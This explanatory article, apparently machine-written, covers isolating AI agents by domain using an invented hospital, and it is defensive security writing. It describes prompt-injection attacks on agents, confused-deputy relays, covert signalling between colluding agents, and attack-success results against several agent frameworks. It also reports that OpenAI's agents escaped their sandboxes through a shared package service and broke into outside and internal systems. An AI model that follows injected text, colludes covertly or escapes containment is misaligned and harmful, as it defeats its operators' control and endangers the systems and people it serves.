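# Whether isolating AI controllers by domain can prevent contamination and attack

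## What isolation between AI controllers is meant to prevent

In a system built from several AI models, isolation means giving each area of work its own model and limiting what can pass between areas. For example, one model might control a building's doors while another handles a firm's payments. Isolation is meant to stop a mistake, leak or break-in from spreading beyond the area where it starts. Computer scientists studied how to separate ordinary programs in the 1970s and early 1980s. The same problem now arises with language models that use tools to read files, send email and place orders, and that often work in groups.

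Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, sort known attacks and defences by the boundary where isolation first breaks. One of their five boundaries is between models. They write that a message crossing it should remain a bounded contribution to the receiver's work and never become an unverified control signal. "Bounded" is hard to define here, because any message that contributes something also changes something in the receiver.

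### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital runs three AI systems. One operates the doors and ventilation, one places orders and reads suppliers' email, and one answers staff questions using patient records. Each system works in its own *domain*, a set of data, tools and effects governed by one security policy. The purchasing domain, for example, includes the order book, the supplier mailbox and the power to spend money.

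A *controller* is the AI system, usually a language model with tools, that decides and acts within one domain. For example, a building controller can unlock the loading door but cannot place an order. A *cross-domain command* is an instruction sent from one domain to cause an effect in another, such as the message "unlock the loading door" sent by the purchasing controller to the building controller.

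Isolation is meant to prevent both unintended contamination and deliberate attacks. *Contamination* occurs when content, stored state or training from another domain changes a controller's behaviour in a way the policy does not allow. For example, suppose the purchasing and building controllers share a memory store, where purchasing has noted that one supplier's requests are always urgent. The building controller retrieves the note while deciding whom to let in, and opens a side door for that supplier's salesman. An *attack* is a deliberate attempt to cause an effect in a domain, or obtain information from it, against its policy. A thief who poses as a supplier to get the loading door open is attacking the building domain.

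Contamination can happen under ordinary conditions. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, which other programs cannot read. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) looked for an equivalent in current agents (language models that work through tools) and found none. The results of successive tool calls stayed in the same model context, and any separation was a by-product of the agent summarising a context that had grown too full. Training can also spread contamination. In *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) warn that organisations which share fine-tuning updates could pull one another's models toward distorted goals, because each applies its own reward signals and sees only part of the result. They list no earlier work that demonstrates this, so it remains a plausible risk.

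A designer often cannot tell at the time whether a forbidden request came from an attacker, a model's error or a model's misdirected goal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore argues that security rules should hold whatever the cause.

### The email and the loading door

Suppose a supplier emails a hospital's purchasing mailbox to say that a delivery will arrive at 6.30 the next morning and to ask for the loading door to be unlocked. The purchasing controller passes the request to the building controller, which refuses because it takes no commands from other domains.

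The purchasing controller also enters the delivery in the schedule, as it normally does, and sends the building controller an ordinary delivery notice with the supplier, dock and time. The building controller needs notice of deliveries because its own rule is to unlock the loading door when one is due. It unlocks the door at 6.30, the time chosen by the writer of the email, although no controller has carried out a command from outside its domain.

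Opening the door for the lorry is the intended result if the hospital ordered the goods, because somebody connected the two controllers to allow such deliveries. If no order exists and a thief sent the email, the thief has operated a lock with nothing but an email address. The building controller may receive the same notice, word for word, in both cases.

So refusing commands and excluding influence are different properties. Write B(x, m) for what the building controller does, given its own inputs x and a message m from another domain. Refusing commands means that for any command c,

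B(x, c) = B(x, no message).

Excluding influence means that for any two messages m and m′ whatever,

B(x, m) = B(x, m′),

which is close to what computer scientists call noninterference. A building controller that met the stricter condition would never learn of a delivery, and the hospital would need a person to carry the news from one screen to the other. What the hospital wants lies in between: a notice may decide when the loading door opens, for goods that somebody really ordered, and may decide nothing else. Whether a separation can hold influence to such a limit, and how anyone could check that it does, is the central question about isolating controllers.

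Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, reach a similar distinction from the side of the single agent. They separate the case in which a model mistakes data for an instruction from what they call judgment manipulation, where the model follows no planted instruction and an outsider still steers it. Their example is a model that reviews scientific papers and gives a better mark because the paper praises itself. They state the requirement as

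J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where q is the user's request, d the untrusted material the model must read, δ an addition that does not alter the correct answer, and J the resulting decision. None of the defences they reviewed meets all the conditions they set. The ones that strictly control which tools a model may call do nothing for this condition, because a biased review involves no forbidden call.

Even a controller with perfect judgment in this sense could open the hospital's door to a thief. The delivery time is relevant information that the building controller is supposed to act on. If the time is false and the controller can't check it, the controller will unlock the door even though its reasoning is sound.

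### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Refusing commands would be easier with conventional software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a request is data. The database engine then never executes that part, whatever it contains.

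Such a cure cannot be applied to a language model. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the output of tools as one continuous sequence, with only special markers to show where one ends and the next begins. The same machinery processes all of it. As David C points out, the model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), so developers who try to separate instructions from data are imposing a distinction that the technology lacks.

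The resulting weakness is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text supplied as data as if it were an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The injection is indirect because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. The hospital's supplier could likewise include a line in the email telling the purchasing controller to record the delivery as already approved. If the purchasing controller complies, the building controller receives a properly formed notice from a source it has good reason to trust, and its refusal of commands is never triggered.

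Developers have tried several remedies inside the model, including training it to rank instructions by source and marking untrusted text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews this work and finds partial reductions in risk but no general solution. The studies use different agents, attacks and measures of success, so their figures are hard to compare. High benchmark scores can also mislead, because a benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can rewrite a failed email and send it again. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that human testers and adaptive attacks have succeeded at rates approaching 100% against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

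Preventing every prompt injection would solve only part of the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile data can corrupt the values a model passes to its tools, such as the hour on a delivery notice, even when the model follows no instructions contained in that data.

### The confused deputy

The loading door also has a precedent from the days of shared mainframes. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and the company had given it permission to write in its home directory so that it could save them. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler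 overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

The compiler's code was correct until someone added the permission. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its installer and its user, and no way to specify which authority it was using for each task. A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that someone with less authority misuses in this way. Hardy's remedy was to have the user hand over the file's name and the right to write to it as a single object (a "capability"), so that a user without the right could not name the file at all.

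In the hospital, the building controller has authority over the door, and the email's author gives the controller a reason to use it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because nobody can yet fully repair them the way a programmer can repair a compiler like Hardy's. He advises limiting what a fooled model can do and keeping language models out of tasks where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

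The confusion is harder to detect when a request passes through several controllers. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent systems, traces an attack in which outside content enters legitimately, honest agents relay it, and it reaches an agent with powerful tools. Each step looks valid when checked alone, so the violation is visible only when someone traces the request's origin and the authority behind it along the whole chain.

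### Leaks and declared channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program could store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send it in a message. Less obviously, it could encode the data in the bill it issues, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that a second program can read the data from changes in the machine's speed.

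Lampson distinguished the bill, a legitimate channel that could also carry hidden information, from covert channels, which were never intended to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. The term *covert channel* now also covers information hidden within permitted communication. Ko and colleagues describe a hypothetical modern counterpart of the bill, in which a purchasing agent writes a unit price sometimes as 12.45 and sometimes as 12.450. The extra zero carries one bit to another firm's stock-keeping agent, signalling when to overstate what it needs, and every order passes the format check. The example shows why structured messages, which consist only of predefined fields, can reduce the hidden information agents exchange but not eliminate it.

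Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson called that rule "quite impractical". He thought a trustworthy supervisor could in principle block the remaining routes, though with drawbacks. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the easier option of limiting how much information can escape. He estimated that a restricted form of bill might leak only a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson was worried about information getting out, while the loading door example is about influence getting in, but any channel that lets purchasing inform the building controller also lets purchasing affect it.

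Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, made isolation a requirement that an engineer could check. His *separation kernel* is a small piece of software that divides one computer into partitions, each of which runs as though it had its own machine. There must be no channels between partitions "other than those explicitly provided".

Rushby's example is an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network. The side that handles readable text must pass its data through the encryption unit, but it also has to send packet headers around that unit unencrypted. A simple program, the censor, checks that the traffic on this bypass looks like headers. Rushby argued that the important question is which channels exist, since the two sides have to communicate. The kernel works without reference to the security policy. It guarantees that no other route exists, and the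 censor has to check what travels along the permitted one. Rushby claimed only that a censor could reduce illicit traffic to an acceptable level.

The delivery notice is a declared channel in this sense. A faultless separation kernel beneath the hospital's three controllers would stop the purchasing controller from reaching the doors by any hidden route, but it would still deliver the thief's notice unaltered.

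### Where an attacker may stand

How strong the isolation must be depends on the access an attacker starts with. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions. An attacker outside the system, such as the writer of the supplier's email, controls only content or services that the controllers read. An authorised user is allowed to send requests to a controller but abuses that access. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's payroll model for the highest salary in a department and its personnel model for the name of the best-paid person there. The two answers, each harmless alone, together reveal that person's pay.

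An attacker may also take over one of the controllers. A thief who controls the hospital's purchasing controller can issue well-formed delivery notices for any hour of the night. If the building controller's only defense is to refuse commands, it won't stop the thief, because a delivery notice is not a command. Finally, an attacker may control shared infrastructure, such as the message router, the common memory, or the monitoring system. An attacker who controls the hospital's message router can change the time on a genuine notice after the purchasing controller has sent it.

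Attackers in the same position can have different capabilities. One outsider can only send email, while another also runs the supplier's website, from which the purchasing controller fetches order confirmations. Yang and colleagues therefore want any security claim to state the attacker's position, what the attacker controls, and which property the system protects.

The attack can also come from the agents themselves, with no outsider involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how they did it. OpenAI had placed the runs in separate sandboxes, but all of them could reach the same service for downloading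 software packages. The service's shared, writable storage gave the agents an undeclared channel for exchanging messages between runs, and they also used the service to get around the limits on their network access.

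## Deciding what each controller may accept from other domains

A designer can write a separation policy as a list of what a controller must refuse from other domains or what it may accept. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended listing permissions and refusing everything else, because omissions are then easier to notice. If a permission is omitted, a legitimate request fails and a user soon complains. An omitted prohibition lets forbidden access succeed, and may go unnoticed because people doing ordinary work don't try forbidden things.

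### The table of permitted flows

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the domains, and for each one the data it holds, the effects its controller can cause and the outsiders who can send it text.
2. Ask the people who do the work which facts must cross between domains, and write an entry for each, with its sender, receiver, fields and purpose.
3. Refuse every message that has no entry.
4. For each entry, name the person who may delegate that authority, to which controller, for what purpose and for how long.

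For the invented hospital's three domains, the first step shows that the building controller also runs the heating and holds door schedules and room temperatures, and that strangers can write to the purchasing mailbox. The hospital's table lists senders down the left and receivers along the top.

| From / to | Building | Purchasing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building** | Own work; smoke detectors and call points release the fire exits directly | Monthly supply request: item, total quantity | Fire notice from the alarm panel: zone, time |
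| **Purchasing** | Delivery notice: number of an approved order, dock, time | Own work | Nothing |
| **Records** | Daily heating notice: ward, open or closed tomorrow | Nothing | Own work |

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, gives similar advice in its guideline *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*. It calls for an "Allowed Communications Matrix" that lists which types of agent may communicate, filters that pass only authorised types of data, and a written rationale for each boundary. The filters matter as much as the matrix because, without them, letting the purchasing controller message the building controller would allow a request to open the side door as well as a delivery notice.

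The fire alarm needs its own rules because a delay can kill. Detectors and call points release the exits over a direct circuit, with no language model or message check in between. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives a shop's emergency exit as an example of a safe default, because outsiders can't enter through it and insiders may use it only in an emergency. Likewise, when the hospital's alarm goes off, the exits should open from the inside, while the loading door and the drug store stay locked from the outside. Otherwise a thief could get in by setting off a false alarm. For the same reason, no other domain may raise the alarm. If an email to purchasing reports smoke, a person reads it and goes to a call point.

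Even a heating request can reveal information about patients. The obvious entry for heating would let the records controller request a warm room when a patient is due. If it requests heat in room 12 at two o'clock (illustrative figures), anyone who can read the heating logs, including a maintenance contractor, can infer that room 12 will have a patient. The request contains no name or diagnosis, so a filter that searches for patient data would pass it. Saltzer and Schroeder counted this kind of inference, which they called traffic analysis, among unauthorised releases of information. The intruder sees only the pattern of use and works out some of the content from it.

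Removing fields from the request would not help much, since the request itself shows that a patient is coming. The hospital instead permits one daily notice per ward, sent at a fixed hour and stating only whether the ward will be open. As a result, some empty rooms are heated. A nurse who wants one room warmer turns up the radiator by hand.

### Why a list of forbidden commands is too weak

If a hospital banned only the command "unlock the loading door", a delivery notice could still cause the door to open. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly. Authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs it may interact with. Karp (2026), in an online discussion of the two terms, gives the example of a service that updates a database on request.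 Someone with permission to call the service has authority to make the update, even with no permission on the database itself.

The purchasing controller has no permission to operate the loading door, but it can get the door opened by sending a delivery notice. For each message the policy allows, its writer should therefore ask what the receiving controller would do if the message were false. The hospital can limit the harm from a false delivery notice by accepting notices only for orders that a member of staff approved before the supplier wrote, and only during set hours, such as six to eight in the morning. A thief who has taken over the purchasing controller and found a genuine order number can still choose when the door opens within those two hours.

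Chains of permitted messages are harder to see. Write T(i, j) = 1 if the table permits some message from domain i to domain j, and 0 if it permits none. Influence can travel from i to j in two steps whenever some third domain k has

T(i, k) = 1 and T(k, j) = 1.

The hospital's table has two empty cells, from purchasing to records and from records to purchasing, but information can still pass in both directions through the building domain. From records to purchasing, the building controller receives information about which parts of the hospital are in use and later orders supplies. If it ordered air filters room by room according to use, the supplier would receive a rough record of where patients had been, so the table permits only a monthly total for the whole building. From purchasing to records, a supplier's email shapes a delivery notice that reaches the building controller. The alarm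 panel sends the fire notices because, if the building controller sent them, a misleading message could lead to a false evacuation of a ward.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, extends this kind of check to a whole enterprise. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages directly. Direct links count in both directions, because an agent that only hands out tasks still gets results back, and the results can carry injected text. To keep the graph from joining everything to everything, he keeps an arrow only if the two agents' powers lie far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two actions a and b is

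d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth, in the organisation's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two resources with only the whole hospital in common (D = 0) are at least 1/2 apart. Two in the same department (D = 1) are at most 1/4 apart. A threshold of 1/2 thus keeps the links between departments and drops those within one.

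Applied to three hospital controllers in three departments, the method would correctly flag all of them, but that result is not very informative. The method is more useful in a firm with hundreds of agents, where nobody can trace the chains by eye. Parisel offers it as a cautious screening model and reports no experiment. An arrow means that influence is possible, and someone still has to check whether anything flows along it.

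### Who may delegate what

A table of permissions protects little if a controller can change it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem by asking whether a user called O'Hara could find any way to access file X. The answer depends on whether O'Hara is on the file's list, whether he can alter the list, and whether he can alter who may alter it. Parisel cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that such questions are generally hard to decide unless the system restricts how rights can spread. The simplest restriction is to bar every controller from editing the table or passing on its authority.

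A delegation rule for the loading door could let the stores manager authorise the purchasing controller to announce deliveries at the loading dock, for orders that staff have approved, until the goods arrive or the day ends. The rule would bar the purchasing controller from passing this authority to another agent and let the manager withdraw it at any time.

The time limit keeps old permissions from piling up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to an agent's lasting identity, and to require explicit reauthorisation for anything outside the task. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that an agent may infer helpful steps but should not give itself new authority, and that a request for confirmation should say what the action will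 actually do. For example, a stores manager can judge a request that reads "Unlock the loading door at 6.30 for this supplier's lorry", but not one that reads only "Continue?"

*AgentCap* (2026) describes how software can enforce such rules. A policy engine issues a token for a particular action, and it can refuse a token that would give the session a forbidden combination of powers. If a supervising agent passes the work to another, a gateway accepts the second agent's call only after tracing the delegation back to the original token. The engine also checks where the values in a request came from, so it can allow a payment that the user asked for but reject a recipient that the agent found in a document. This check suits values the user knows beforehand, but only the supplier knows when the hospital's delivery will arrive. The hospital therefore has to accept this one value from an untrusted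 source and rely on the permitted hours to limit the harm.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles govern how the table should work. *Least privilege* means every program and user works with the smallest set of rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a right.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that developers find least privilege hard to follow because agents are valuable for their flexibility, so developers are tempted to grant many tools at the start. The paper applies the principle at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the values in the call, the data that comes back, and the authority that a sub-agent receives. The values are critical for the building controller because they determine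 which door opens and when. An audit described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that three agent frameworks controlled which tools an agent could reach, but none checked the values in each call by default. A hospital that relied on such defaults could give its controller a tool to unlock the loading door and find that it also unlocked the drug store.

Withholding a tool that has more privilege than the task needs is safer than trusting a capable model not to use it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

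*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. In the hospital, a *mediator* does this by comparing each message between controllers with the table. The mediator is an ordinary program, not a model. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the hospital cancels an order at six, a check made the previous evening must not allow the door to open at 6.30. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to language-model agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. They call for the system to check each attempt, not only the first, and to remove any extra right as soon as the action that needed it ends.

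The controllers must also be unable to change the mediator's rules. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) presents such a system, which tracks the flow of information between agents and tools and applies fixed rules to it. Ji and Wu report that it blocked several forms of privilege escalation, including a confused-deputy attack between agents, with few false alarms. Such rules can stop a controller from exceeding its permissions, but they can't correct a permission that was too broad from the start.

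### Domains in different organisations

The hospital has one management that can decide what goes in the table. Ko, Jeong and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, name seven challenges for agents that belong to separate organisations with no common authority.

| Challenge | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Unvetted dynamic grouping | Agents join and leave a team, and inherit privileges, without proper checks |
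| Collusion | Some agents coordinate secretly, for instance through hidden signals in prices |
| Conflicting incentives | Each agent serves its own organisation at the expense of the shared task |
| Distributed self-tuning | Separate updates, or shared fine-tuning, pull the models away from their intended goals |
| Lost provenance | Nobody can establish which agent contributed what to a result |
| Context bypass | Someone splits a forbidden request into parts that each domain accepts |
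| Confidentiality and integrity | A receiver can't verify an answer that rests on data it may not see |

This is a position paper. Ko and colleagues argue for most of the seven failures from plausible scenarios, not experiments, and their remedies are also proposals. They say earlier research partly covers collusion and confidentiality but does not cover the other five. The list is useful for questioning a policy, but it doesn't show how often each failure occurs. A table of permitted flows also does little about conflicting incentives or self-tuning, where every message may be acceptable and the problem is what the agents are trying to achieve.

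A receiver that can't tell where a message came from can't apply the right entry in the table to it. Suppose the supplier's own AI agent combines a haulier's message with a warehouse report and writes to the hospital. A digital signature can prove that the supplier sent the result, but not which part came from the haulier, and the hospital's logs begin only when the message arrives. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls for records of which agent produced each message and which tool output each decision used. Two organisations would have to agree to keep and share such records. Ko and colleagues suggest training each agent to leave a faint statistical mark in its text, but acknowledge that the mark would have to survive rewording by the next agent. Labels that travel with the data are another approach, at least within one system.

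### The payroll and personnel agents

The contractor who questions a company's payroll and personnel agents, in Ko and colleagues' example, carries out a context bypass that needs no message between controllers. The payroll agent gives the department's highest salary, s, without a name. The personnel agent names the best-paid person, p, without a figure. The contractor now knows that

salary(p) = s.

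Even if payroll had a strict rule against disclosing any named person's pay, and personnel could see only how salaries rank, both agents would have followed their rules. A table of flows between the two would not reveal the problem either, because only the contractor combines their answers. The policy therefore has to cover what each controller may tell both people and other controllers.

Saltzer and Schroeder had a version of the problem in 1975, when they asked what someone could deduce from a salary file that released averages but no individual figures. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls the modern form composition and judges it the kind of leak that step-by-step controls address least. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for agents that work in sequence.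 Suppose each agent i meets a limit

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ,

where I measures how much its output Oᵢ reveals about its own secret Sᵢ. The chain as a whole can still leak far more than these separate limits suggest.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested the pattern in 119 invented scenarios. They gave each defending agent a table that was harmless by itself, such as one matching customer numbers to names or to purchases. An attacking agent then questioned the defenders one after another to work out a sensitive fact. In matching scenarios, the questioner wanted something innocent that also required several answers. Each cell below gives the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, then the share of innocent ones in which the questioner succeeded.

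| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons from its own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Each agent also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Agents pool their question histories, and any one can veto | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so the leaks are close to a worst case for these scenarios. The data were synthetic, and one model, Qwen3-32B, acted as both attacker and judge. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5 did here with the simplest defence.

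Pooling gave the best balance for two of the three models, but it works by removing some of the isolation. The personnel agent can veto the second answer only because it learns what the contractor asked payroll. In the hospital, sharing histories would create a new flow of information out of the records domain, and staff questions about patients can be as sensitive as the answers. Ko and colleagues would instead give each domain a filter that reads a whole session, but they admit that some leaks would remain when answers that each follow their own domain's rules are combined. They recommend cautious policies that account for what an outsider could learn by combining answers. For payroll, that could mean refusing to disclose the highest salary in a small department to anyone whose work doesn't require it.

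### How a policy error shows in practice

If staff approve the same exception every week, the table probably lacks an entry that the work needs. Suppose the hospital's night staff override the mediator 40 times in a month (an illustrative figure) to let in urgent blood deliveries. The table then needs an entry for blood deliveries that specifies the door, sender and hours, rather than a general right to open doors at night. Until that entry exists, the staff who approve exceptions will learn to approve them without reading them. Zhang and colleagues warn that people decline to adopt burdensome security measures or switch them off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends that evaluations count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

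A shared administrator account is often a sign that people are bypassing the table. FINOS calls for separate service accounts and no shared credentials between types of agent. If the purchasing and building controllers both log in as "admin", the mediator can't identify which of them sent a request, so it can't choose the right row of the table. The log won't show which controller sent the request either.

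The hospital can test for the remaining fault, messages whose origin nobody can state, by tracing some recent door openings back to an approved order or a member of staff. Ko and colleagues propose continuous versions of this test, such as measuring the share of messages between domains that carry a valid signature, and suggest halting the system if a measure falls below a threshold such as 0.9. That threshold may be adequate for routine reports, but for a loading door it would allow up to one message in ten to be untraceable, when a single such message could let a thief in.

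## Separating the controllers' contexts, tools and credentials

A table of permitted flows protects the hospital only if the controllers have no other way to affect one another. If the purchasing and building controllers run on one machine under one login, a thief who takes over the purchasing controller can read the password for the door system and open the loading door without sending any message that the mediator could refuse. The hospital therefore has to separate each controller's model context, memory, tools, credentials, processes and network access.

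### What a compromised controller can reach

A model's *context* is the text it works from at a given moment. If one model handles purchasing and runs the building in the same context, a supplier's email can change how it applies the rules for the doors. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) measured how far such an attack spreads in VanillaGPT, a baseline system built for the study in which several apps shared one model and one context. Some attacks had to manipulate two apps in turn to steal data. Of those that succeeded with the first app, 81.3% also succeeded with the second.

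Evidence on the other five comes from *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, the May 2026 study that found no deliberate isolation of contexts in the four open-source agents it examined. The study also included attacks on those agents. OpenClaw is a general assistant that runs on the user's computer. IronClaw is a rebuild of OpenClaw with more attention to security, Nanobot is designed to have a small codebase, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container, a closed-off environment with limited access to the host computer.

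*Memory* consists of the notes an agent keeps between sessions. In one test, a user told the agent a secret and a different user asked for it. All four agents revealed it. In another, the researchers installed a skill (a package of instructions and code that extends an agent) containing a script that overwrote the agent's memory files. This worked on all three agents to which the test applied. If the hospital's controllers shared a memory, a false note from an email could remain there months after the email was gone.

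If controllers share *tools*, a hijacked purchasing controller can call the door program directly. Separate tool lists are not enough if an attacker can change the program that a listed tool runs. According to the study, a malicious skill can overwrite a helper script, so that the agent calls a trusted tool but runs the attacker's program. The hospital should therefore set each controller's tools in advance and prevent the controllers from changing them.

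An attacker who has another controller's *credentials* (its passwords and keys) doesn't need that controller's tools. The researchers put a secret in a file in the user's home folder and asked each of four agents to fetch it. Only OpenClaw sent it over the messaging channel. The safest arrangement keeps keys away from the model. An ordinary program holds the key to the door system and uses it only for calls that pass the program's checks.

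Separate *processes* stop one running program from reading another's working memory, and file permissions protect each program's settings and logs. Each controller also needs its own limit on *network access*, because the purchasing controller has to fetch order confirmations from suppliers' websites and the building controller has no reason to contact them. The limit has to cover every outbound channel. NemoClaw was the only one of the four agents that refused to fetch an arbitrary web address, but like the other three, it sent an unrequested message to a stranger.

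The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
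| Sandbox protecting the host and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on web access and messages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

A sandbox confines a program to part of the computer. The three agents that used one resisted nearly all the attacks in that row, but the sandbox did little to separate the people and skills inside it from one another. Similarly, a single container around all three hospital controllers would protect the hospital's server but leave patient records accessible to the purchasing controller.

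These results come mostly from default settings and one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122b. When the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, without tuning the attacks to it, only 5 of the original 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, but 6 of the original 7 still worked on IronClaw. A more careful model helps, but whether it refuses depends on how the attacker words the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first declined to reveal another user's secret in IronClaw, but a simple prompt injection changed its answer.

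### Five boundaries as a checklist

The five boundaries in the July 2026 survey by Jing and colleagues cover the places where text or authority enters an agent system or moves within it, so they can be used to check a design for omissions. The right-hand column applies them to the hospital.

| Boundary | What to ask | The hospital's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Can a user's words change the standing rules, or stay in memory afterwards? | The records controller starts each staff session with a fresh context |
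| Agent and tool | Can a tool's description or output steer what the controller does next? | Each controller has a fixed list of tools, with descriptions that hospital staff wrote |
| Agent and execution | What checks an action between the model's output and its effect? | The door program rejects any unlocking outside the permitted hours |
| Agent and agent | Can controllers influence each other without passing the mediator? | They share no memory, files or login |
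| System and environment | Which outside content and state can the system read or change? | Only purchasing reads outside email and websites |

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. Jing and colleagues note that a model reads them before it uses any tool, so they can bias which tool it chooses. If suppliers could add their own ordering tools to the purchasing controller, a description that praised one supplier might lead the controller to order from that supplier.

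Damage often appears somewhere other than the boundary where isolation first broke. For example, if text hidden in a supplier's email causes the loading door to open, isolation first broke at the purchasing controller's email tool. A stronger check at the door would not stop the same trick from working on payments. Jing and colleagues also warn that a sequence of tool calls can be harmful even when each call looks harmless.

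### IsolateGPT, step by step

Wu and colleagues designed IsolateGPT in 2024 for assistants that use third-party apps, and published it at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. A central *hub* handles the user's requests, and each app runs in a *spoke*, a separate process with its own language model instance and memory.

1. The hub's operator receives the request. The operator is an ordinary program, so no wording in the request can persuade it to act differently.
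2. The hub's planner, a language model, reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the installed apps. It picks the email app and notes that the drive app may have to help.
3. The operator starts a spoke for the email app and, with the user's permission, passes it the request and the data it needs.
4. The spoke's model works out that it needs a file. It tells its own operator, also an ordinary program, which asks the hub for that function without learning which app provides it.
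5. The hub returns the permitted format for the request and the reply, with a temporary identifier for the other spoke.
6. The email spoke's operator fills in the format. The hub shows the user what one app wants from the other, and adds a warning if its own plan did not foresee the request.
7. If the user agrees, the hub forwards the request to the drive app's spoke. The file comes back by the same route, again with the user's consent, and the system asks once more before it sends the email, because nobody can undo that.

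The models in the two spokes therefore never write to each other directly. The operators drop any message that doesn't fit the agreed format. They can check a date or a whole number automatically, but free text may hide an instruction, so the design relies on a person to read it.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on both systems with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (0613). They took most of the attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark and added 544 that tried to steal data from the assistant's memory. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always carried a warning. IsolateGPT's attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal) therefore depends on the user. It would be zero for someone who always refuses and could approach 7.6% for someone who always clicks "allow".

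Four case studies show the effects of the separation. In one, a taxi app told the model to add $10 to a rival app's fares. The attack worked in VanillaGPT but failed in IsolateGPT, where neither app could reach the other. In another, a malicious email told the assistant to send out private documents from the cloud drive and delete the evidence. This attack failed in IsolateGPT because the user refused the request.

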